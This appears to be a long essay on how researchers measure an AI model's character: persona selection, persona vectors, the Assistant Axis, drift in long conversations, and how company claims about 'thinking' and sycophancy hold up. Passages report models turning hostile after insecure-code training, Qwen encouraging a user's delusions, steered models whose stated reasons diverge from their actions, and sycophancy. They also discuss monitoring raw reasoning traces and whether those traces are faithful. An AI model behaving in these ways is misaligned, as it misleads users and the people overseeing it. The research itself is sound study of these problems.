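The tester should run each situation, and any questionnaire, in a fresh conversation, because the model's earlier answers can otherwise influence its behaviour. If the claim is about the model and not about one product, the tester should also try several system prompts. Short conversations can't show whether the behaviour lasts through a long one, so that needs its own test.

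A program can check whether an answer changed, but people should rate qualities such as warmth or caution. The raters shouldn't know which model wrote a reply, and at least two should rate each reply so that the tester can measure how well they agree. A judge model can then rate a larger sample if its ratings match theirs.

Researchers should also give the same situations to other models and, where possible, to people. Comparing models shows whether the behaviour is distinctive or typical of assistants. Testing people gives a realistic standard for the questionnaire. If people's answers correlate with their behaviour at only 0.2, requiring 0.8 from a model would be unfair.

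Weak links are hard to detect, however. To have an 80% chance of finding a true correlation $r$ between models' self-reports and their behaviour, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about

$$N = 3 + \left(\frac{2.8}{\operatorname{artanh} r}\right)^2$$

models. That is about 47 models for a correlation of 0.4 and 194 for a correlation of 0.2, far more than any of these studies compared. Someone who only wants to know whether one model stands its ground doesn't need the questionnaire at all, because the observed replies answer that directly.

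## Following a model's character inside the network and through long conversations

Song and colleagues could identify models by their habits on new tasks, so models behave in characteristic ways. It is less obvious whether such a habit belongs to the model, the persona or a single running instance. *The Artificial Self* points out that people can coherently draw the boundary of an AI's identity around any of these.

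If caution belongs to the network, the model should stay cautious even when a user tells it to play a reckless pirate. If caution belongs to the default persona, it should appear in every new conversation without such instructions, but may disappear when the model plays the pirate. If it belongs to one conversation, it may not appear in the next.

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that users interact with "virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads", not with an abstract model or a piece of hardware. Keeling and Street (2026) describe an objection from Jonathan Birch, who denies that such characters have minds. He argues that several language models may help to produce one conversation, so no single lasting entity corresponds to the character. This objection matters less to whether a character has a personality than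 to whether it has a mind, because a pattern of behaviour can recur whatever produces it.

### Playing a part or being trained into one

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, proposed thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. Pretraining data includes a huge number of novels, scripts and interviews. When a prompt describes a helpful assistant, the network continues the text as such a character plausibly would. The conversation then adds to that description or overrides it, so the character can change. This explains, by text prediction alone, how Microsoft's Bing chatbot could be a polite search assistant in February 2023 and also tell a user it was in love.

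In their view, the network doesn't even settle on one character in advance, but keeps open all those that fit the text so far. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks the model to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions, and finally gives up and asks what it was. If the user then regenerates that last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits all its earlier answers. A player who had chosen an object at the start would name the same one every time. (A model that wrote its choice in a hidden trace could do so too.)

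Shanahan and colleagues were describing models straight after pretraining, and said it was unclear how far later training changes that description. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) agree that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and propose that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On their account, the Assistant's traits largely explain how the product behaves.

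Their best evidence is that training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior elsewhere. Models trained to write insecure code that nobody had asked for also began to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. This didn't happen when the training prompts openly requested the same code. A programmer who secretly writes insecure code is probably malicious, unlike one who is only following instructions. If training only added separate habits, the wording of the request shouldn't have made this difference.

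The two accounts overlap, but they imply different behaviour in a finished model. If the model is only improvising from a short description, its character should vary widely between new conversations. If training has selected one character, that character should appear in most new conversations, and training that changes one behaviour should also change others that usually go with it. The habits that Song and colleagues recorded fit the second account better. The game of twenty questions doesn't contradict this, because a model can have a consistent manner without having chosen an object.

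The selection account is hard to refute, though. Claude Haiku 4.5 once worked out that 3 + 5 = 8 was correct, answered "No", and then reversed itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network tried to portray a consistent character and failed. That may be right, but if every odd reply can be explained as a failed portrayal, no reply could count against the account. They say they are unsure how complete it is.

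They also report a more informative experiment. A user promises the model one task if a coin lands heads and another if it lands tails, but the message breaks off just before the result. One task is among those Claude Sonnet 4.5 most prefers, such as a dice problem, and the other is harmful. The model has to continue the *user's* message. In one example, heads led to the dice problem, and the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The preference held across 50 versions. Before post-training, the same model mostly gave the two results about equal probability.

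So post-training had affected more than the Assistant's turns. This doesn't establish that the network has goals of its own, since it may just have learned to expect harmless tasks in this format. In another case, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without chat markers, and it continued the text as part of a programming file. The Assistant's character therefore seems to depend heavily on the chat format, but also to have some effect outside the Assistant's turns.

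### Finding a direction for a trait

If a network represents character traits, researchers should be able to find them in its internal activity and change them. In 2025 Runjin Chen, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic and others introduced persona vectors, a method for doing this. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, the method can run automatically from a plain description of a trait.

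Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, applied it to altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model. They wrote 50 moral dilemmas with the help of another model, and had Qwen answer each one under five instructions to be altruistic and five to be selfish. A judge model scored the answers, and the researchers kept the pairs in which the altruistic answer really was altruistic and the selfish one wasn't. They averaged the activity $h$ at one layer over each group and subtracted:

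$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{altruistic}} - \bar{h}_{\text{selfish}}$$

Real activity is a list of thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the averages are (5, 2) and (3, 3), then $v$ is (2, −1). To steer the model, the researchers add a multiple of $v$ to its activity while it writes:

$$h' = h + \beta v$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, activity of (4, 4) becomes (5, 3.5). Researchers can also use $v$ as a probe by measuring how far the activity already points in that direction.

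Sun and Zhang then had the model divide $100 between itself and another player. It gave away $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with $\beta = 3$. With steering, the word "utility" almost disappeared from its explanations, and "kind" appeared about once per answer. Because steering is a causal intervention, this is good evidence that the network represents something related to generosity that affects what it does.

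But strong steering towards selfishness sometimes made the model offer more, so the direction wasn't a simple scale from selfish to generous. In several games, steering with a direction for forgiveness made the model sound more forgiving but act less so. After a betrayal, for example, it wrote about rebuilding confidence but sent the other player only about $30. Someone who read only the model's explanations would have concluded that the steering had worked.

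A trait should also hold across situations. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 directions and found that many had much less effect when the model summarised text or wrote emails than when it responded to the kind of prompt used to find them. The directions also may not match human traits. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites research in which directions for the Big Five worked well as probes but steered behaviour more weakly, and other research in which the five directions weren't independent.

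Steering a model doesn't show how it behaves without steering. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) measured 53 traits in two open models, with and without steering. A trait counted as natural if the model scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering and steering added no more than 10 points. It counted as steerable if the score started below 70 and rose by at least 10. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful, were natural in both models. Of 19 general traits, three were natural in Qwen3-8B and seven in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

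The second model therefore appears to have a more definite default character. However, gpt-oss-20b was also the judge, so it graded its own answers. A trait that already scores 95 also has little room to rise, so the small effect of steering doesn't show how firmly fixed the trait is.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used the same kind of averaging to map whole characters. They told three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under five different instructions, giving 1,200 answers. After discarding answers that didn't fit the role, the researchers averaged the internal activity for each role and looked for the direction along which the roles differed most.

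In all three models, that direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as evaluator and consultant. Each model's default behaviour, with no role assigned, lay almost at the consultant end. The researchers therefore defined the Assistant Axis as the average activity in the default persona minus the average across the roles. When they steered Qwen away from the Assistant and told it to act as a debugger, it stopped calling itself a language model and introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over ten years of experience.

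They also looked for the axis in models that had only been pretrained. Gemma's leading direction was nearly identical before and after post-training, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers fed both versions the same answers, all written by the finished model. Steering gives better evidence. When they pushed two pretrained models towards the Assistant end and had them continue "My job is to", the models more often described helping professions, such as therapist, and less often a religious purpose. The axis therefore seems to build on ideas of helpful people that the models had already learned, as the selection account predicts. *Many Are My Names* (2026) adds that the distinction between the Assistant and a role may partly rely on the mechanisms that separate an assistant's reply from a story.

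Lu and colleagues then looked for persona drift, movement away from the default persona during a conversation. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with other AI models playing the users. The tested models stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with code or writing. They moved well away from it in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users and in discussions about the nature of AI. In one of these, Qwen at first hedged about whether it was conscious but later encouraged the user's delusions.

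A model's position on the axis was moderately correlated (0.39 to 0.52) with how often it answered a harmful question on the next turn. To keep models near the Assistant end, the researchers set a minimum value $\tau$ for the activity's position along the axis $v$:

$$h' = h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

If $v$ has length 1, the minimum is 5 and the current position is 3, this adds $2v$. If the position is above 5, nothing changes. In Qwen and Llama, the method cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assigned a harmful persona, without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

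Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training moves a model to one region of the space of characters but "only loosely tethers" it there. The steering results and the harmful conversations support this for the three models they tested. But another of their results suggests that the model's position on the axis depends largely on the user's latest message, whereas the word "drift" implies a gradual loss of character. The content of that message predicted 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply.

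The model may therefore be reacting mainly to what the user has just written. If it reacts the same way each time, its behavior fits the stable variation between situations that Mischel and Shoda described in people. The harmful replies would then be a predictable part of the model's character, though no safer. Testers could check this by sending the same emotional message at the start of a conversation and after 15 turns. The study also left out reasoning models, the leading commercial models and real users.

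### The assistant in other languages

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) repeated the procedure on Qwen3-32B in 31 languages, with fewer roles and questions. It compared the resulting directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Similarity to the English direction ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, and was generally lower for languages with less text on the web.

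Measurement noise can't explain the Swahili result. Two separate runs in Swahili had a similarity of 0.886, and two in English 0.969. If both languages shared one underlying direction, the expected similarity between them would be about

$$\sqrt{0.886 \times 0.969} \approx 0.93$$

Chinese was an exception. Its similarity to English was only 0.62, even though a great deal of Chinese text is online. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese persona may include a rule-following component, because Qwen models avoid some political topics in Chinese. They couldn't check this without the training data.

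A different direction may not change behaviour much. In 26 of the languages, the word most closely associated with the axis was "recommendations" or "policies", so most of the axes still related to assistance. When the researchers steered the model away from the Assistant, using a language's own axis produced harmful help only 2.1 percentage points more often than using the English one. They also used machine translations that no person had checked. Still, a personality measured only in English may not describe the same model in Swahili.

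### Long conversations with newer models

Outsiders can't look inside the leading commercial models, but they can test how the models behave after hours of work. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions of people working with AI agents, mostly on software. At various points they copied the session so far and asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was, so that the question couldn't affect the real session. For comparison, they asked the same thing after meaningless filler of the same length. A judge model scored how assistant-like each answer was, from 0 to 3.

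On one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real work than after the filler. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.83 lower, while Claude Opus 4.1 hardly changed. In a later test of newer models (September 2026), Opus 5 scored 1.20 lower, GPT-6 changed very little and Fable 5.1 fell in between.

Across all 57 sessions, the change was already there a tenth of the way through and then shrank slightly. Shuffled text and text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the models seem to adopt a different tone after reading real work of any kind. Most of the 23 models were also continuing a session written by a Claude model, and may have been imitating it.

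The size of the effect depends on which model is judging. When five judge models scored Claude Sonnet 5 across the sessions, their scores differed on whether it had become less assistant-like, but agreed on which models changed more than others. The scale is also debatable. In one example, a model got 3 for denying that it had preferences and 0 for choosing Python, but a company that wanted its assistant to have opinions wouldn't call choosing Python a loss of character.

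Models can also move towards their default persona. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) gave DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT models instructions to be cold or sarcastic. As the conversations went on, the cold personas became warmer in all three, and the sarcastic ones became less hostile, especially in DeepSeek and GPT. Models evidently have some tendency to return to their default persona, even if they can leave it.

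Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, found a similar pull when they had two copies of a model debate each other on 20 controversial topics. They converted the replies into lists of numbers that capture content and style, which can be treated as positions in a space. The conversations started out alike, but each model ended up in its own region of that space, whatever the topic. When two different models debated, they influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku 4.5 drew its partners towards its own style, including its frequent comments on the conversation, while GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. A model can have a recognisable tendency and still behave differently with different partners.

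### New versions and unchanged names

Some behaviour changes a great deal from one version to the next. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, asked 45 models to choose between two reasonable options, such as naming a cat Luna or Willow. He then measured how much more often they agreed when the user wrote "Luna is the better choice, right?" instead of asking neutrally:

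| Family | Earlier models | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | +4 points | −28 points |
| Claude | +7 points | −32 points |
| Qwen | +16 points | −11 points |

When the user sought agreement with "right?", the earlier models agreed slightly more often than with the neutral question, and the later ones agreed much less often. But when Parikh replaced "right?" with "maybe?", all 45 models agreed more often than with the neutral question. It is therefore too broad to say that newer models are less sycophantic.

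Other differences between companies lasted longer. Parikh also put models under pressure, for instance by having a user insist that 5 × 9 is 54. Newer models gave in less often, but how a model resisted depended more on which company made it than on when it was made. Anthropic's models tended to name the user's feelings, warn of consequences and offer an alternative. Google's cited their own nature or rules three times as often as the average model, and OpenAI's gave fewer warnings. These habits could plausibly be part of a company-wide character, although Parikh turned reasoning off where possible and used only one wording for each test.

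A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes daily tests of Claude Sonnet 5 over about a month. On six of those days, the model gave a different date for the end of its training data, wrote comments about 16% longer and rated proposed reforms lower. The company had probably served a different model or configuration on those days. Reports of a model's personality should therefore include the test dates as well as the model's name.

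Even steady answers don't guarantee that the model is unchanged. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful. As the harmful share rose, the network shifted steadily along its internal directions for traits. But with reasoning on, the model's answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on good advice, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse. Kaplan tested only two small models, but the result is a good reason to measure a reasoning model's character with reasoning on and off.

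## Weighing what companies say and what the public comes to expect

Outsiders can test how a commercial model behaves, but they depend largely on the company that sells it for information about how it works. Companies often mix different kinds of statement in one announcement. "The model scored 74% on this exam" is a measured result that others may be able to repeat. "We want the model to be honest" is a design aim, which can be sincere even if the model often misleads people. "The model thinks before it answers" describes an inner process, which an exam score alone can't establish.

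### From "thinks before it answers" to "PhD-level"

OpenAI introduced o1 on 12 September 2024 as a model that "thinks before it answers". In a second post that day, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it had trained its new models to spend more time thinking through problems, "much like a person would". The claim about time is well supported, since o1 writes a long trace and scores higher when it spends longer on it. OpenAI offered no evidence for the comparison with a person, such as data on whether o1 and people make similar mistakes.

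The second post also reported that GPT-4o had solved 13% of the problems in a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, while "the reasoning model scored 83%". Those figures match the AIME results in the first post, which gives more detail:

| Model | One attempt at each problem | Most common answer among 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
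| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

The 83% therefore took 64 attempts at each problem and came from o1, which OpenAI hadn't released yet. Users that day got o1-preview, which averaged 44.6% in a single attempt. The second post attributed the results to "the next model update" but left out the 64 attempts. The improvement over GPT-4o was real, but a reader could easily have expected almost twice the score that the released model would get.

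OpenAI was more careful when it compared o1 with experts. It had people with doctorates answer difficult questions in physics, chemistry and biology, and o1 did better. OpenAI added that this didn't mean o1 was "more capable than a PhD in all respects".

That caution had mostly disappeared by the launch of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'* quotes the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that using GPT-5 "really feels like talking to an expert in any topic". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) likened using it to chatting with a helpful friend with "PhD‑level intelligence". Both statements describe how the product feels to use. The closest measured result in the announcement came from an internal test, which outsiders couldn't repeat. On work tasks from over 40 occupations, GPT-5 was at least as good as experts in roughly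 half the cases.

The same language appears in the product. Paying ChatGPT users could choose "GPT-5 Thinking" from a menu, and the encyclopedia article *GPT-5* includes a screenshot of the message "Thinking longer for a better answer", with an option to skip the wait. The label is accurate and useful if users take it to mean that the model is writing a trace, but it doesn't show whether the trace reflects how the model gets its answer.

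OpenAI also wrote that GPT-5 "knows when to respond quickly and when to think longer". In the same announcement, OpenAI explains that a component called a router picks a model for each request and learns from signals such as when users switch models by hand. This explanation is more informative than the word "knows", and it means that two questions a tester types into ChatGPT may go to different models.

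### Descriptions of an intended character

In June 2024 Anthropic described how it trained Claude to show traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness, partly by having the model rank its own replies on how well they fitted those traits. In January 2026 it published a long constitution setting out the values and character Anthropic hopes Claude will have. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and care.

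These documents are good evidence of what the companies want. Anthropic's are also evidence about training, because the company uses the constitution to train Claude. But they can't show whether the training worked, just as a school's behaviour policy doesn't show how the pupils behave.

Testers can still use these documents, because each one commits a company to predictions it wrote down in advance. A questionnaire would be a particularly poor test of those predictions, because a model that has learned from a description of its character may repeat that description when asked, however it behaves otherwise.

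One of OpenAI's aims for GPT-5 was to reduce sycophancy, and at launch it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. This is a measured result, but OpenAI ran the test itself, and Parikh's comparison of "right?" with "maybe?" suggests that such figures can depend heavily on wording. OpenAI also introduced four optional personalities, Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd, so anyone who describes GPT-5's personality has to say which setting they used.

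### The trace behind the unit distance proof

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its model had disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about the unit distance problem, whose exact answer is still unknown. Outside mathematicians checked the proof, and OpenAI linked to what it called an "abridged version" of the chain of thought. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine, "We have released the chain of thought", but two human experts had produced the published summary with Codex, another OpenAI model. Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* reports that mathematicians had also rewritten the published proof, and that OpenAI didn't release the model's original output.

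This makes no difference to the mathematics, because a mathematician can check the proof whoever wrote it up. It does matter for Bubeck's other claim, that the model reasons as a human would, since the published text may read like human reasoning partly because two humans edited it. People who summarise a piece of work usually leave out the dead ends, repair unclear steps and put the ideas in a sensible order. A reader would need to see what such editing removes to judge whether the model worked as a mathematician does.

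Outsiders also can't alter a step to test whether the trace affected the answer, because they have neither the trace nor the model. *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3 mini models thought process* (2025), a news story, mentions that OpenAI's summaries of its models' traces were sometimes wrong. Without the original trace, a reader who finds a mistake can't tell whether it came from the model or the summary.

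OpenAI's reasons for hiding raw traces included competitive advantage and monitoring. It wanted to be able to read the traces for signs that a model was, for example, manipulating a user. It argued that this would work only if it didn't train the model to make its traces presentable, and it didn't want to show customers the unfiltered text. It acknowledged that the policy had disadvantages. Willison, a software developer, objected to not being able to see how a model had handled a prompt.

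OpenAI's argument about monitoring is a reasonable case against showing raw traces to every customer, but it doesn't rule out giving them to independent researchers. OpenAI also said the argument holds only if the trace is "faithful and legible". Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and Anthropic and was on Anthropic's first reasoning-model team, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning encourages faithful traces.

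An earlier episode shows the value of outside checking. In 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to Smithsonian magazine, the model had found solutions that were already in the literature. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that listed the problems as open, called the announcement a "dramatic misrepresentation". Bloom later helped to review the unit distance proof, and his earlier criticism makes that review more credible. He could correct the Erdős claim because the literature is public, but nobody outside OpenAI could correct a mistaken claim about a private trace in the same way.

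Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist at Leiden University who studies computing, made a broader complaint about the May announcement. He said OpenAI had disclosed nothing about its methods, the prompts people wrote, the training data or the computing power used. OpenAI did publish success rates for different amounts of computation, but it measured them after verifying the first proof.

### Whether the name matters

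McDermott used the term "wishful mnemonics" for program names like "UNDERSTAND". A company's customers are in a worse position than the researchers he warned, because they can't read the program to see what the name refers to. One could follow his advice by renaming "GPT-5 Thinking" to "GPT-5 with a long trace" and checking which claims still seemed justified. The new name wouldn't change the exam scores, but the comparison with a person would need separate evidence. Kambhampati and colleagues similarly propose "derivational trace" as a neutral term for intermediate text, whether a person, a conventional program or a language model wrote it.

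Bubeck appeals to usefulness, since OpenAI is trying to build models that solve important problems. Mitchell grants that usefulness can sometimes be enough. She points out that AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures, seems to work even though nobody knows which statistical associations it relies on. When people can check each result, as they can with a proof, they can manage without knowing how the model reached it.

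Users often can't check a model's answer. A manager who asks a model whether to close a factory won't learn for years, if ever, whether the advice was good. The manager has to decide how far to trust the way the model reached its answer, and a label like "thinking" suggests that the answer rests on reasons. Companies can reasonably defend the product by saying it is useful, but that is a weak justification for the label.

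Critics have interests too. Kambhampati has argued for years that language models can't reliably plan on their own, so strong evidence that they reason would count against his position. In IBM's *GPT-5 wants to be your coder, tutor and thought partner*, PJ Hagerty flatly rejected Altman's comparison with an expert. Hagerty promotes AI for IBM, which sells competing products. Apple also develops its own models. An interest is a good reason to ask for the data behind a statement, but it doesn't make the statement false. Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve somewhat more weight, as with Izmailov's doubts about traces and OpenAI's admission that people didn't prefer o1-preview's answers on some language tasks.

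### What people believe about chatbots

Surveys give very different figures for how many people think chatbots reason or feel, partly because the questions differ. *The increasingly human-like way people are engaging with language models* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2025) reports a January 2025 survey of 500 American users, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Of these users, 39% thought the model they used most showed a capacity to think and reason at least some of the time, and 40% thought it acted as if it understood them. Only 22% said it seemed to express empathy, and 11% sadness. Even these figures may overstate how many people believe chatbots have feelings, since a chatbot can seem sad to someone who doesn't believe it feels anything.

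TechRadar's *Survey says most believe generative AI is conscious* gives a much higher figure from a University of Waterloo study, in which 67% of 300 people believed that ChatGPT could reason, feel and be aware in some form. This figure combines abilities that a person might accept or reject separately, and "in some form" can include a very weak belief, so the result doesn't show that two-thirds of people are confident that ChatGPT has feelings.

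People who turn to chatbots for company or emotional support tend to go further. Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) surveyed 1,000 of them in May 2026, and 43% agreed that AI understood them as a person, while 36% agreed that it cared about their well-being. But they make up only 27% of American adults who use the internet. The 43% therefore correspond to this share of adults online:

$$0.27 \times 0.43 \approx 12\%$$

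The center didn't put the question to everyone else, so the total could be higher.

Many people make the opposite mistake. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analysed a survey of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research. Asked what happens when someone puts a question to ChatGPT, 45% said that it looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21% that it follows a script of prewritten replies. The second answer roughly describes Block's imaginary machine. Despite years of announcements about thinking and reasoning, a large share of the public evidently doesn't know that these models generate new text.

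Company statements are also only one possible source of people's beliefs. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that about half of the 5,119 adults surveyed didn't use chatbots, and that 8% thought first of robots or science fiction when they thought of AI. The Next Web (2026) reports that 59% of Americans in Pew's research distrusted companies on AI, which is a reason not to assume that the public accepts whatever companies claim.

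### Experiments on wording and displayed traces

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in humanlike language changes people's views of it. Most of the 815 American participants read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films and products. Some read that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read a version that referred to "the mechanisms behind them". All participants answered questions before and after, such as who is responsible when AI causes harm and whether it will replace doctors.

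The researchers compared the changes using Bayes factors:

$$BF_{10} = \frac{P(\text{results} \mid \text{the wording has an effect})}{P(\text{results} \mid \text{the wording has no effect})}$$

A value of 5 means that the results are five times as probable if there is an effect as if there is none, and a value of one-fifth means they are five times as probable if there is none. When the researchers combined both technologies, 12 of the 13 measures favoured no effect and the other was inconclusive. For language models alone, seven favoured no effect, five were inconclusive, and one gave weak evidence of an effect on how people rated AI against human teachers.

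Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe and became more negative about AI's effect on society, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change. The method could therefore detect a change in opinion after a single session, at least if the change was large.

This is fairly good evidence that humanlike wording has little immediate effect on general opinions about AI. It is much weaker evidence about whether such wording leads people to believe that AI reasons, because none of the 13 measures covered whether AI reasons, understands or feels. The participants had also presumably read such language for years, so a few more pages might have little further effect. Hou and colleagues accept that repeated exposure could have effects they didn't measure.

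Displayed reasoning may matter more. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high-school graduates to judge DeepSeek-R1's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. There were 25 people in each group:

| What people saw with the problem | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
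|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures don't support this, because the trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged. Each percentage comes from roughly 100 judgements, so the standard error of the 15-point difference is about

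$$\sqrt{\frac{0.604 \times 0.396 + 0.750 \times 0.250}{100}} \approx 6.5 \text{ points}$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 27 points. The true uncertainty is probably greater because each person made several of the judgements. Summaries, which are closer to what commercial products display, made a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

The same experiment shows another sign of misplaced trust. People accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful, although only half of the answers in the experiment were right. They accepted 35.6% when they didn't find it helpful. But people may call a trace helpful because they already believe the answer, so the difference doesn't show that the trace caused their trust.

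*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment with a fictional model called Theta, whose answers came with or without supporting details. According to a summary by Palod and colleagues, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while contradictions in the text made them rely less on wrong ones.

These experiments show that the text displayed with an answer can affect whether people accept it. They don't show that company statements make people believe models reason. That link is plausible but is still an assumption, as is any effect of a "thinking" label by itself. A direct test would give everyone the same answers after the same delay, but half would see the message "Thinking" and the rest would see "Processing". Researchers would then ask how much people trusted each answer and, separately, whether they believed the program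 reasoned.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and made it ChatGPT's default model in place of GPT-4o. The company described the new model as "less effusively agreeable", with fewer unnecessary emojis. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again.

The protest shows that these users expected a character to last, and that they associated that character with a particular model rather than with ChatGPT as a whole. It doesn't show that GPT-4o had one lasting character. Its manner had changed twice earlier that year under the same name, when OpenAI released an update that made it excessively flattering and then reversed the update.

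Users evidently noticed a difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5, and OpenAI had intended one. But they knew which model they were using, and some were upset before they had compared the two carefully. A better test would give them unlabelled replies from both models to the same new messages and measure how often they could identify GPT-4o's. If they did much better than chance, that would be good evidence that GPT-4o has a recognisable manner, though not that there are feelings behind it.

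The case also suggests that people can become attached to a model by using it, even if no company claims that the model cares. In the 2026 survey of people who use chatbots for emotional or social purposes, 38% agreed that they would feel a personal loss if they could no longer interact with AI. But strong attachment was far from universal even in this group, and 36% said they wouldn't miss it at all if they could no longer discuss personal matters with AI.

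### Questions to ask about a company's claim

Five questions are useful for almost any claim about a model's reasoning or character. Which model is the claim about, and is it the one people can use? What setup did the company use, including tools, prompts and settings? How many attempts did it make, and on how many problems? Whom or what did it compare the model with? Who could check the result? If the company doesn't answer one of these, the claim may still be true, but readers should limit what they conclude from it. The table applies the questions to three of OpenAI's claims:

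| Question | The reasoning model scored 83% (2024) | GPT-5 is less sycophantic (2025) | A model disproved Erdős's conjecture (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model? | o1, when users could get only o1-preview | GPT-5, which users could get | An unnamed internal model |
| Which setup? | The most common answer among many attempts | Prompts designed to provoke sycophancy | No scaffold for searching through proof strategies, according to OpenAI; prompts undisclosed |
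| How many attempts? | 64 at each problem | Not stated in the announcement | One, according to Quanta Magazine, but OpenAI tried the model on an unstated number of other Erdős problems |
| Compared with whom? | GPT-4o, also with 64 attempts | An earlier OpenAI model | Mathematicians, whose best construction dated from 1946 |
| Who could check? | Anyone with access to o1, after its release | Anyone with access to GPT-5, using their own prompts | Mathematicians for the proof, but only OpenAI for the full trace |
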